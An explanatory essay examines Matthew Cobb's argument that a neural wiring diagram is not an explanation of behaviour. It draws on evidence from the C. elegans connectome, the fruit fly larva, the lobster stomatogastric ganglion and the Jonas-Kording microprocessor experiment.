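# Matthew Cobb on connectomes and the limits of understanding neural circuits

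## Cobb's argument that a wiring diagram is not an explanation

Matthew Cobb is a British zoologist and historian of science who has studied the sense of smell in fruit fly maggots. He is an emeritus professor at the University of Manchester. His book *The Idea of the Brain* (2020) is a history of attempts to understand the brain, from antiquity to the present.

In that book and in later writing, Cobb argues that a complete map of the connections in a nervous system does not by itself explain what the animal does. He makes two claims. The missing-information claim is that such a map omits facts on which behaviour depends. The missing-theory claim is that even complete facts, or an exact computer simulation built from them, would not amount to understanding without a theory of how the network works. The claims are independent and rest on different evidence.

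### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals on branches called dendrites. If the combined signals are strong enough, it sends an electrical pulse down a single long fibre, the axon, towards other cells. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Some synapses excite the receiving cell and others inhibit it, and their strength varies considerably. A neuromodulator is a chemical that changes how neurons and synapses respond, often across many cells at once, so the same circuit may behave differently in a hungry animal than in a fed one.

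A connectome is a map of the connections in a nervous system. Here it means a map that shows every neuron and synapse. It is commonly called a "wiring diagram", a term from electrical engineering. Jeff Lichtman, who maps brains at Harvard, described the method to Carroll in *Jeff Lichtman on the Wiring Diagram of the Brain*. His laboratory sets a block of brain in resin, cuts it into slices about 30 nanometres thick, photographs each slice with an electron microscope, and then traces every cell from one slice to the next, now with software. Researchers published the first connectome, of a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and each receives input from about 10,000 others.

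### The premises

Cobb (2021), in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, gives the argument in its most compact form. Set out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect to which.
2. Behaviour also depends on things that a simple wiring diagram leaves out, such as the strength of synapses, and these differ between individuals.
3. One circuit can produce different behaviours, and different circuits can produce the same behaviour.
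4. So a wiring diagram alone will not explain perception or almost any other part of behaviour.
5. Even a diagram with everything added that an exact simulation needs would yield a simulation, which is a different thing from understanding.
6. So neuroscience needs a theory, or several theories, of how networks of neurons function.

Cobb's Guardian essay *Why your brain is not a computer* (27 February 2020), an extract from the book, makes a similar case for general readers and relies on an experiment with a computer chip.

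Most of the evidence in the 2021 paper concerns information that wiring diagrams leave out. Cobb writes that differences in synaptic strength "do not form part of a simple wiring diagram" and can produce differences in behaviour. He adds that starved worms respond differently from one another, that the lobster's stomach circuit is versatile, and that activity in the human brain is organised differently under anaesthesia even though the physical connections stay the same. He concludes that wiring diagrams, "no matter how complex, are not enough", and that the field needs a theory. This evidence does not support the call for a theory, because if the trouble with a map is that it omits synaptic strengths, the obvious remedy is to measure them. Only the premise about simulation supports the claim that a theory is missing, and Cobb relies on older authors for that premise.

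A toy case shows how far apart the two claims are. Let two neurons inhibit each other while both receive the same steady input *I*. Write x₁ and x₂ for their firing rates and *w* for the strength of the inhibition, and let each rate drift towards whatever its net input dictates:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, I − w·x₂)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, I − w·x₁)

The wiring diagram is the same two arrows for every value of *w*. If *w* is less than 1, the cells settle at the same rate, I/(1 + w). If *w* is greater than 1, that balance is unstable, and any small advantage to one cell grows until it fires at rate *I* and the other falls silent. Someone who has only the diagram cannot tell which outcome will occur. This illustrates the missing-information claim. When *w* is greater than 1, someone who also knows its value can simulate the equations and see one cell win every time, without noticing that 1 is the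 dividing line or knowing why. According to the missing-theory claim, this person can predict the outcome perfectly but does not fully understand the circuit.

Cobb's favourite illustration fits the second claim less well than he suggests. He told Kalb (2020), in *Q&A with Matthew Cobb*, that Eve Marder of Brandeis University and her colleagues have studied the thirty or so neurons of the lobster's stomach for decades, but can neither explain how the structure produces the rhythms nor use models to predict how changing one part will affect the rest. He told Eagleman (2025), in *Why has the brain always been our hardest puzzle?*, that Marder knows "everything about those neurons", down to the genes and hormones, and still cannot do either. But an exact simulation would predict the effects of a change even if nobody had a theory of the circuit. When a model predicts wrongly, something in it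 is wrong or missing, so a failed prediction is first of all a sign of missing information.

### Leibniz, Meyerott and Sutherland

The oldest argument Cobb draws on comes from the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see cogs and wheels moving, but nowhere "would we find anything that would explain a perception", as quoted in *The mysteries of the brain*, a review of Cobb's book (Marsh, 2020). Cobb dates the argument to 1712, but the well-known version is section 17 of the *Monadology*, which Leibniz wrote in the summer and autumn of 1714, according to Strickland in *The Monadology*, and which appeared in print in 1720. Leibniz had already used the mill in a letter to Pierre Bayle, probably of 1702.

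Leibniz argued for a much stronger conclusion than Cobb does, that matter cannot explain perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* reconstructs his reasoning from his definition of perception. A perception represents a variety of things in a single indivisible subject, but matter always has parts. Anyone who doubts that a perceiver must be indivisible can reject this argument. Cobb evidently does doubt it, since he maintains that "the mystery of consciousness will eventually be solved" (quoted from the book in American Scientist's *Making Sense of the Brain*, 2020).

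Cobb keeps Leibniz's picture of a visitor who sees every part and understands nothing, but the picture is weak as a general point about machines. A visitor who knows that a real mill grinds corn can follow the drive from the water wheel to the stones and understand the mill rather well, just by looking at the parts and how they connect. If looking fails with the brain, there must be some further reason. Perhaps there are too many parts, or the important facts are invisible, or nobody knows what the parts are for. The only such reason Leibniz offers is indivisibility.

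In 1946, Roland Meyerott, a Yale physicist, asked how the neural units of the visual area combine so that an animal can locate an object and act on what it sees. He thought a wiring diagram was unlikely to answer this, even if anatomists could trace it uniquely, because the problem involves intervals of space and time. Explaining behaviour would require combining the diagram with "a theory based on the properties of the neural elements".

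This argument succeeds. A diagram of connections does not show how long a cell takes to respond or how quickly it tires, and circuits with identical connections can differ in both. The two inhibiting neurons above would take turns firing, instead of one permanently silencing the other, if each slowly fatigued while it fired. Meyerott stops short of the missing-theory claim, though. He asks for facts about the elements and a way of putting them together, but he does not say what to conclude about someone who already has all the facts.

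Stuart Sutherland, a British psychologist, took up that case in 1974. He granted his opponent a complete wiring diagram of one human brain, the exact probability of transmission at every synapse, and "everything else necessary to build an exact simulation". Even then, he wrote, "we would merely have succeeded in simulating its workings." Because Sutherland grants all the information, further measurement can't answer his argument, and it is the only one of the three that isolates the claim that a theory is missing.

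Whether Sutherland's argument succeeds depends on what understanding is. If understanding a system means having an account of it short enough to reason with, like the rule that one cell silences the other when *w* exceeds 1, then he is right, because a program that reproduces every pulse in a brain need not contain any such account. Eagleman suggested to Cobb that large language models, the artificial neural networks behind current chatbots, raise the same difficulty, since people built them and still cannot explain what they do, and Cobb agreed. But Sutherland's argument does not show that a short account of the brain exists, or that a simulation would not help researchers find one. An exact simulation would let them silence any cell, alter any synapse, rewind and try again, which is impossible in a living animal, and it is hard to think of a better tool for finding a theory.

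### What Cobb leaves open, and what he proposes

Cobb accepts that mapping can be useful. In support of the wiring metaphor, he quotes the neuroanatomist Lennart Heimer, who wrote in 1971 that the diagram could not itself explain the human mind but was a prerequisite for explaining it. Cobb considers the metaphor harmless because every biologist knows that neurons are not wires. In the Guardian essay, he acknowledges that connectomes may yet reveal new principles of brain function, and also that there may be no single theory of the brain.

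Alex Gomez-Marin, a neuroscientist in Alicante whom Cobb cites, goes further than Cobb and argues that if the aim was ever to understand the worm's behaviour, its connectome taught researchers "virtually nothing". Gomez-Marin (2021) adds, in *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, that the connectome is in many ways "probably not even necessary as an explainer of cognition". Cobb's premises imply only that a map is insufficient, which is compatible with Heimer's view that it is indispensable.

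Cobb proposes starting with very small networks. He thinks it is "an error" to try to build a theory from the human or mammalian brain downwards. He wants researchers to study circuits in which they can establish, cell by cell, the physical connections, which cells tend to be active together, and which cells actually influence which. Theorists could then test their models against these circuits. He told Kalb that some theoreticians currently "operate in a vacuum" because nobody knows enough about any brain to test what they propose.

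According to American Scientist, Cobb estimates in his book that understanding a maggot's brain will take fifty years. He writes in the 2021 paper that applying a theory from small networks to the human wiring diagram will be "the work of centuries", and he gave Kalb a similar forecast for explaining how consciousness arises. These are a practitioner's guesses, based only on the slow progress on lobsters, worms and maggots.

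By August 2025 Cobb was a little less gloomy. He told Eagleman that the field still lacked ideas, but he wondered whether the stagnation he had seen in the 2010s was ending, and whether an AI system given all the connectome data might find the answer "without even telling us what the damn ideas are". Unless somebody could work out what those ideas were, this would again be prediction without understanding, which does not count as success by Sutherland's standard.

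Theory may also be less scarce than Cobb suggests. American Scientist's reviewer complains that Cobb shies away from the mathematical side of the subject, and in places admits that he does not fully understand it, although some of its concepts are "indispensable elements of promising, current theories of brain function".

### The case for making the maps

Cobb cites a 2016 article by Anne Churchland and Larry Abbott as one sign that neuroscientists are uneasy about collecting data without a framework. Abbott, a theorist at Columbia University, is also one of the most enthusiastic advocates of connectomes. He divides the field's history into Before Connectome and After Connectome in *The Connected Connectome*, a Simons Foundation account of work on the fruit fly.

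The two attitudes are compatible because Abbott wants to use a map to check theories. Without one, he says, a theorist "can think of a zillion ways to get the job done", and the aim is to find the way the fly uses. His colleague Srinivas Turaga, who builds models of the fly's visual system, adds that a map is most powerful when it shows that two neurons do not connect, since that rules out every model in which they do. A map also matches each artificial neuron in a model to a particular real one, so an experimenter can record from the real cell to check the model's prediction.

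The best example is the fly's sense of direction. Vivek Jayaraman's group recorded neural activity in flies as they turned on a small floating ball in a virtual-reality arena, and proposed that a patch of activity travels around a ring of tissue in the brain as the fly turns, like a compass needle. In their model, the connections varied around the ring as a sine wave. Abbott thought the theorists had assumed this to keep the mathematics easy, but the map later showed that the synapses do follow a sine wave. Cobb could also cite this episode in support of his argument, since the theory came first and the map confirmed it, much as Meyerott recommended. But it weakens his pessimism about the pace of progress, because theory and wiring already agree for this circuit in a brain of some 100,000 neurons.

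Lichtman would often start with the map. He told Carroll that until researchers have a wiring diagram, the route from sensation to movement is a mystery they can discuss only in theory, and that hypotheses that start from real data are safer than those that start from a guess. On this view, people who complain that a connectome explains nothing by itself misunderstand its purpose. *The Mind of a Mouse* (Abbott, Bock and colleagues, 2020), which Lichtman co-authored, argues for mapping a whole mouse brain. It compares such a project with large ones in genomics and astronomy, which matter less for settling any single question than for letting people keep asking new questions of the same data.

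Some of the expected benefits hardly depend on understanding in Cobb's sense, because a doctor could use them without a theory of the whole brain. Lichtman hopes that maps will show whether the brains of people with schizophrenia or autism are wired differently, and how. Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist who helped automate the tracing of neurons, told Zimmer (2025) that current drugs are "incredibly blunt instruments" and that targeting a single type of cell would be more precise.

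The researchers who map connectomes do not dispute that a wiring diagram leaves out information. Turaga says that the physiological properties of most neurons and synapses are still unknown, and that they strongly affect how a model performs. Lichtman says that the diagram shows where information could flow but not how it actually flows.

Lichtman disagrees with Cobb about theory. To understand something, Lichtman says, is to have a compressed version of it that lets one forget the details, and he suspects that the brain has none: "If there were, the brains would've been simpler." He compares it to a dictionary, which nobody can summarise. If he is right, a complete description is the most that anyone will get, and no science of the brain could meet Sutherland's demand. Yet his own account of the worm gives a reason to doubt this. He says the worm has far more wires than an engineer would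 have used, and that many of its weak connections, which differ from one animal to the next, may be noise. If so, its nervous system can probably be described more briefly than by a complete wiring diagram.

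## How far wiring explains behaviour in the worm, the maggot and the lobster's stomach

Cobb ends his 2021 paper with three small nervous systems whose wiring, he says, nobody can yet understand: the worm's, the maggot's and the one that runs the lobster's stomach. He uses them to show how far off an explanation of the human brain must be. When he wrote, researchers had a connectome of the worm, only parts of one for the maggot, and a great deal of information besides the wiring for the lobster's stomach.

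### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, in a 340-page article that people in Sydney Brenner's laboratory half-jokingly called "the mind of a worm". *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a 2011 study, reported that the connectome had a major gap in the ventral cord, which runs along the belly, and that earlier attempts at a whole diagram had assumed without justification that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of others. Researchers have since published more complete maps of both sexes, including the muscles.

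The worm's response to touch best shows the value of its wiring map. A worm touched near the head backs away, and one touched near the tail moves forward. Martin Chalfie and colleagues, White among them, worked out the circuit in *The Neural Circuit for Touch Sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans* (1985). They traced the synapses from six touch-sensing neurons, through five pairs of intermediate cells, to the motor neurons that drive the muscles. This narrowed the search to a handful of cells. They then found out which of those cells mattered by killing selected ones with a laser and watching which part of the response disappeared.

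Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University, who has studied the worm for decades, thinks such successes are common. In Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, she answered people who say that nobody knows how the worm's brain works with "Yes, we do!", and she credits the connectome with much of what researchers know about the worm's rapid behaviours. Her view is hard to reconcile with Gomez-Marin's verdict that the map taught researchers "virtually nothing". But touch is a favourable case because it is a quick reaction with few steps between sensation and movement. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, concedes that after decades of work with the map, the circuits behind behaviour "remain incompletely described" and the functions of many neurons are still unknown.

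The most thorough test of the worm's wiring is *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* by Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023). The team stimulated neurons in the head one at a time and recorded which others responded. They bred worms whose neurons respond to a focused beam of light and carry a protein that glows when calcium rises inside the cell, a sign of activity. They used coloured labels to identify each neuron. They immobilised each worm but kept it awake, and stimulated a different neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes. With 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

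Some of the results matched the map. Pairs with a direct connection were more likely to respond than pairs without one, and the likelihood fell as the shortest route between two cells grew longer. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed the strict test for a functional connection. The other 94% were not necessarily silent, because many gave results too variable to classify either way. Yet a large fraction of directly wired pairs passed an equally strict test for having no functional connection.

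A count of the synapses between two neurons covers only their direct connection, but signals also travel between them through other neurons. To include these indirect routes, the team built a model from the connectome, used gene activity to estimate which synapses excite and which inhibit, and stimulated the model's neurons in the same way as the real ones. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to respond more strongly in the animal, but the model predicted the size of responses across all pairs very poorly. Its R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average every time, was below 0.

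The team then let a computer choose the strength and sign of each synapse to best fit the measurements, with the only constraint that it couldn't add connections missing from the map. Agreement with the measurements improved but stayed poor. So synaptic strength, the omission Cobb mentions most often, can't be the whole problem, unless the model's simplifying assumptions are to blame.

Some of the missing signals travel outside synapses. Neurons can release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, a smaller share of neuron pairs responded, and the responses fitted the wiring somewhat better. The clearest example is a neuron called RID, which has few and weak outgoing synapses. Stimulating it produced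 strong responses in three types of neuron that were not expected to respond, given the anatomy, and in the mutants those responses shrank or vanished. The team found 53 pairs that seem to communicate only through this kind of release, at about the same speed as other pairs. Neuropeptides can also reverse the effect expected from the anatomy. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the chemical machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but a peptide causes it to excite AIY instead.

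The experiment has weak points. The added genes slowed the worms to 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, and a synapse that is silent in an immobilised worm may work in a moving one. The model also needed assumptions about timing that could be wrong. Randi and colleagues reply that the silent synapses and the responses to RID conflict with the map under any model, which seems right. They also suspect that signalling by drifting peptides suits a very small animal and may be slower or weaker in a large brain.

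Cobb's own evidence from the worm concerns differences between individuals. He attributes the different responses of the starved worms in Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) to different changes in the activity of their synapses. He suggests that part of the cause may be the small differences in wiring that Witvliet and colleagues (2021) traced through development. Researchers can study variation in wiring by mapping more worms, but more maps will reveal any effect of hunger on how existing synapses work only where it leaves a visible trace.

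Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) compared the worm's wiring with its measured signals, treating each as a network. *PRX Life* published their paper, *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, in September 2025. The neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, form a distinct group in both networks. But they found that the hubs, the well-connected cells that also connect heavily with one another, are not the same set of neurons in the two networks. Anyone who picks out important cells by counting their connections on the map may therefore pick the wrong ones.

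The anatomical hubs still matter, though. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, from September 2026, cites experiments in which inhibiting several of them disrupted the pattern of correlated activity across the brain. It also says that some features of the wiring predict function robustly, particularly in the circuits for locomotion, but it calls the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour "unresolved".

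All this is strong evidence that information is missing, but much weaker evidence that a theory is missing. Randi and colleagues predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better from their measured responses than from synapse counts or the model built from the connectome. That improvement came from better data and didn't require a new principle.

### The maggot

Cobb's book and his 2021 paper came out before anyone had a complete map of a maggot's brain. *Useful road maps*, a review from December 2020, lists mapped circuits for touch, movement, feeding, smell and parts of the learning centre, and describes the full central nervous system of roughly 15,000 neurons as "within reach". When Cobb complained in 2021 that nobody understood the wiring in the maggot's brain, much of it was still unmapped. His complaint described the field fairly, but it could not show what a complete map would fail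 to explain.

In March 2023, Winding, Pedigo and colleagues published the complete map of a fruit fly larva's brain in *The connectome of an insect brain*. The larva was in its first stage after hatching, and the map contains 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synaptic sites. Of these neurons, 480 bring signals into the brain. The map does not cover the rest of the central nervous system, including most of the nerve cord.

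The team sorted the neurons into 93 types using only their connections. Neurons of the same type turned out to have similar shapes, and neurons already known to do similar jobs usually landed in the same or related groups. A neuron's connections are evidently a good clue to what it does. The map also showed that about a third of the synapses depart from the textbook picture, in which axons signal to dendrites, and most of these run from one axon to another.

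Winding and colleagues looked for hubs in the larva's brain, meaning pairs of matching neurons, one on each side, that receive strong connections from at least 20 partners and send strong connections to at least 20. They found 26 pairs, and 19 of them take signals from the output cells of the learning centre, known as the mushroom body, or send signals to the cells that drive learning there. One of these hubs combines what the larva has learned about a stimulus with its inborn preference, and can make the larva more likely to approach or avoid the stimulus. The map shows where that neuron is, but researchers had to experiment on it to discover what it does.

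The team could not assign a quarter of the synaptic sites to any neuron, mostly because the sites lie on small fragments of dendrite that are laborious to trace. It argues that these sites would mainly add to known connections and are unlikely to reveal strong new ones. Weak connections are a bigger problem. Two-thirds of all connections consist of only one or two synapses, and most of those have no match on the other side of the brain. The team could not tell whether this reflects tracing errors or accidents of development, so it concentrated on strong connections. It also suggests that weak connections might hold a cell at a certain voltage, add noise, or make one larva behave differently from another. Settling that requires recordings from living larvae, which suit such experiments because they are transparent and geneticists can switch chosen neurons on or off while the animal crawls.

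*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (June 2026) reports that the network's overall response depends on how many connections neurons have and how strong those connections are, while the exact wiring determines where inputs go and the patterns of activity in the mushroom body. This result comes from a mathematical model and may not hold for a living larva.

In 2025 Cobb described a maggot neuron that fires faster the further the animal's body stretches. This one cell has 130 inputs and 200 outputs. "And that's just to say, 'Hey, I've stretched,'" he says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. He uses the example to show how little real neurons resemble the on-off units of early computer models. It does that well, but it is less useful as an argument against connectomes. A simple gauge would need no input from other neurons, so the 130 inputs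 presumably adjust the signal to whatever else the animal is doing. The wiring suggests this, and recordings from the cell could test it. The cell's complexity makes it laborious to explain, but doesn't show that wiring and recordings together would fail to explain it.

Evidence from the maggot gives modest support to the missing-information claim and very little to the missing-theory claim. The map is less than four years old, and physiological studies still lag behind it.

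### The lobster's stomach

Lobsters and crabs grind their food in a part of the stomach called the gastric mill. Eve Marder studies the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that produces a slow rhythm for the muscles of the gastric mill and a faster one for those of the pylorus, the region behind it. The pyloric rhythm repeats about every second and a half in lobsters, and biologists can explain its outline quite well.

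Three electrically coupled neurons act as a pacemaker and fire in bursts. In the simplified circuit every synapse is inhibitory, so each burst silences two kinds of follower neuron, the lateral pyloric neuron (LP) and a group of pyloric neurons (PY). When the inhibition fades, the followers rebound and fire, LP before PY, and then the pacemaker bursts again. Working this out would take more than a diagram of the connections, because one also has to know that the pacemaker bursts on its own, that the followers rebound, and how quickly each synapse acts.

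Even then, the same wiring can do different things under different chemicals. In *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (2024), researchers applied a neuropeptide to a crab's ganglion. The gastric mill rhythm started, and a neuron that had fired only in time with the pyloric rhythm began to take part in both. In *From the connectome to brain function* (2013), a review Cobb cites, Bargmann and Marder argue that besides the connections, one needs to know how individual neurons behave over time, how neuromodulators change them, and which circuits work in parallel.

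Cobb told Eagleman that the puzzle is why these neurons produce their two rhythms "and not others", when models suggest they could produce more. But Marder's group has reported that the pyloric circuit alone generates many different patterns when researchers apply various modulators.

The group's best-known result concerns how tightly the circuit's properties must match if it is to work. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced the pyloric circuit to three model neurons (the pacemaker, LP and PY) and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Four of the synapses could take any of five strengths, including zero, and the three synapses onto PY could take six. Simulating every combination gave

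5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 model circuits.

Of these, 4,047,375, or 20%, fired in the right order. The team then measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, in 99 real lobsters and kept only the models that fell within the normal range on all 15. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses covered the whole range of strengths tested. The seventh, from LP to PY, had to be weak in nearly every working circuit, as it is in the real animal.

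Cobb's description of such findings as the same behaviour arising from "very different circuits" could mislead, because these models all share one wiring diagram, except where a synapse had strength zero. The models differ only in the strengths of their synapses and the properties of their cells. The result means that nobody can infer from a normal rhythm which values produced it, but one can still calculate the rhythm from known values, as the simulations did. The opposite finding is a bigger problem for explaining behaviour from wiring diagrams. Models with identical synapses, strengths included, produced very different rhythms when their neurons differed.

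### Predicting the effect of one change

Marder's papers contain several predictions about how changing one component would affect this circuit. The 2004 models imply that strengthening the synapse from LP to PY should usually spoil the rhythm, and that changing the pacemaker's own speed should change the speed of the whole circuit. These predictions are hard to reconcile with the statement in Cobb's Guardian essay, quoted by Mind Matters (2020), that "we still cannot predict the effect of changing one component" of the circuit.

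Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 model circuits with similar rhythms but widely different settings. Each had 34 conductances, which set how easily particular currents can flow. Twenty-seven belonged to the neurons' own membranes and seven to the synapses. The team randomly varied one set or the other by up to 100%, ran 1,000 variations at each size of change, and counted how many circuits kept their rhythm. In all 100 models, changes to the neurons' own currents disrupted the rhythm more than changes to the synapses. This general prediction about the circuit weakens the case for relying on wiring, because the properties that matter most belong to the cells.

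The same paper also supports Cobb's argument. Identical changes could have drastically different effects depending on which neuron they affected, and two models with the same rhythm could tolerate different changes. Fournier and colleagues call the boundaries between working and failing "hard-to-impossible to characterize" even in one circuit. Two lobsters whose stomachs churn the same way may therefore react differently to the same interference.

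So Cobb's statement is too strong about the circuit in general but about right for an individual lobster. To predict how a given animal's circuit will behave, a researcher would need that animal's own conductances, which can vary severalfold from one lobster to the next. The difficulty is a lack of information, since Marder may know which genes, channels and hormones are involved without knowing the conductances in the particular stomach she is studying.

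The models give better evidence for the missing-theory claim, because Prinz and colleagues chose every value themselves and so had complete information and an exact simulation. They could explain the rhythm of some circuits. When PY fired before LP, for instance, it was because LP was getting mainly slow inhibition and PY mainly fast, so PY recovered sooner. But for many other circuits, they wrote, the properties of the cells and synapses offered "no immediately obvious explanation" of the behaviour. That is Sutherland's predicament on a small scale. The worm and the maggot cannot yet provide such a case, because too many facts about them are still missing.

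Rebound from inhibition, a pacemaker that sets the speed, and greater sensitivity to the cells' own currents are all parts of a theory of the lobster's stomach. The theory is not yet complete, and *Intrinsic noise reveals the stability of a neuronal network* (2025) still describes the origin of the pyloric rhythm as "not rigorously understood". Cobb's case for a missing theory is strongest in this circuit of about 30 cells, which researchers have studied for decades and can simulate.

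## The microprocessor experiment and what it shows

In the Guardian essay, Cobb uses an experiment on a computer chip to settle a dispute about reverse engineering, which means working out how a system functions by examining its parts and their connections. According to Cobb, Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, wants neuroscientists to study the brain this way, much as they might a computer. Cobb contrasts this with the view of Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and later worked on the brain. By Cobb's account, Crick said in 1989 that the task would be like reverse engineering "alien technology", and expected it to fail because evolution had given the brain no overall logic.

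Marcus and Crick disagreed less than this pairing suggests. In *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, Marcus (2015) maintains that the brain is a computer, but he thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever connect neurons and synapses directly to human behaviour. He wants researchers to look for an intermediate level of basic operations, such as building a sequence or routing information from one area to another. He does not believe the brain is tidily designed either, and wrote a book, *Kluge*, about its haphazard evolution. In Nautilus' *Will We Reverse-Engineer the Human Brain Within 50 Years?*, he says that researchers know where the brain does its computations but not how, which he compares to explaining politics by saying that it all happens in the Capitol building.

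Crick sounded less hopeless in a 1993 recording, published by Web of Stories as *Understanding the brain through reverse engineering*. If a car suddenly becomes very loud, he said, people can guess that the muffler has gone because they designed the car and know what each part does. Nobody designed the brain, so studying it is like taking apart a gadget from "a foreign culture", but one with no ideas behind it. He called the problem very difficult but said researchers were "groping towards" the principles.

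### A chip with a known ground truth

The idea of testing biologists on a machine came from Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists collecting many radios of the same model, blasting them with metal particles, and noting which damaged part went with which fault. Eric Jonas, then at Berkeley, and Konrad Kording, then at Northwestern University, wanted a machine that was more complicated than a radio but that people still understood completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console.

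The chip has a ground truth, an independently known correct answer that researchers can check a method against. As Jonas put it in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level". Anyone with the textbook can check what a method finds on the chip, whereas nobody can say for certain whether an impressive picture of a brain is right.

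A project called Visual6502 had already mapped the chip exceptionally well. Its members dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a light microscope in 72 overlapping tiles, and traced the circuits with software and by hand. They identified 3,510 transistors, each a switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls the current between two others. They could not photograph the layer that would have revealed another 1,018 transistors of a second kind, so they inferred those from the rest of the circuit, using their knowledge of how such chips work.

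The Visual6502 team used the map to write a simulator that could run real games. Jonas and Kording used three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each, enough for more than 250 frames of video. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and the map did not include the hardware for a joystick.

Jonas and Kording said in advance what would count as understanding the processor. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the numbers pass from registers, small stores that hold one byte each, to an arithmetic unit, and the result goes back to a register or to memory. Then the cycle repeats. The arithmetic unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each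 built from a few transistors. Students of electrical engineering learn this hierarchy, and Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to it.

This standard is stricter than reproducing the chip's output. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defends a similar standard, arguing that a description that preserves only the input-output relation shows what function the circuit computes but not how it computes it.

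### What the methods found

Jonas and Kording first took their algorithm for sorting neurons into types by their connections and ran it on the part of the chip around three registers. One group it found contained the transistors that store information from one clock tick to the next. Two others were mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse, and another controlled the flow of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. This is a respectable result, similar to what Winding and colleagues achieved with the maggot. But the transistors are all physically the same, so the "types" reflect their places in the circuit, and a list of those places falls well short of explaining the instruction cycle.

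Jonas and Kording next recorded the transistors' activity, treating each switch from off to on as a neuron's pulse. A tuning curve shows how a cell's firing rate varies with some feature of the world. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. Such tuning would look like a discovery in a visual neuron, but none of the five transistors that Jonas and Kording display is directly involved in setting brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture differed between stages of the game.

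The pair then looked at 64 transistors together. Any two were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated all 64 as independent badly mispredicted how often many would switch at once. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in living tissue and have taken it as a clue to how neurons interact. In the chip, it doesn't help explain how the transistors interact, even though those interactions are simple and known.

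Averaging the activity in each region of the chip, roughly as an electrode or a brain scanner does, produced rhythms that varied by region and had a spectrum that looked much like a brain's. The chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation, whereas some neuroscientists think such rhythms in the brain show how its regions communicate.

To find out which regions influence which, Jonas and Kording used Granger causality. Suppose X and Y are the activity of two regions over time. One model predicts the next value of Y from Y's own past:

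Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂Yₜ₋₂ + … + error

A second model adds the past of X:

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂Yₜ₋₂ + … + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + b₂Xₜ₋₂ + … + error

X is a "Granger cause" of Y if adding X's past activity to a model based on Y's own past improves the prediction of Y. The version used here also took account of the other regions. The analysis correctly showed the registers affecting the accumulator, the register in which results of arithmetic collect. But it also found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's obvious effect on the other registers. Nobody could have told the real effects from the false ones without the textbook.

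The last method, dimensionality reduction, compresses the activity of all the transistors into a few patterns that rise and fall over time. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results. Two matched opposite phases of the processor's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and neuroscientists have no such list for a brain.

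### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

The lesion experiment, which Cobb describes as removing transistors, is the easiest to misread. A lesion usually means disabling a part to see what the system can no longer do. Jonas and Kording jammed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame. For 1,565 transistors, nothing changed by this test. For 1,560, no game started. The remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games and spared the rest. (The paper's methods section gives 200 for two games and 186 for one, which makes one transistor too many.)

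So some transistors are necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games. This doesn't make them Donkey Kong transistors, or mean that the chip has a Donkey Kong region where they are most concentrated. Someone using a typewriter with a broken O key can type "Pitfall" and "Space Invaders" but not "Donkey Kong", yet the key isn't specific to Donkey Kong. It prints a letter that happens to appear in only one of the three titles. If the test also included "Asteroids", a fourth game that Jonas and Kording tried and dropped, the O key would no longer even appear to be specific to Donkey Kong.

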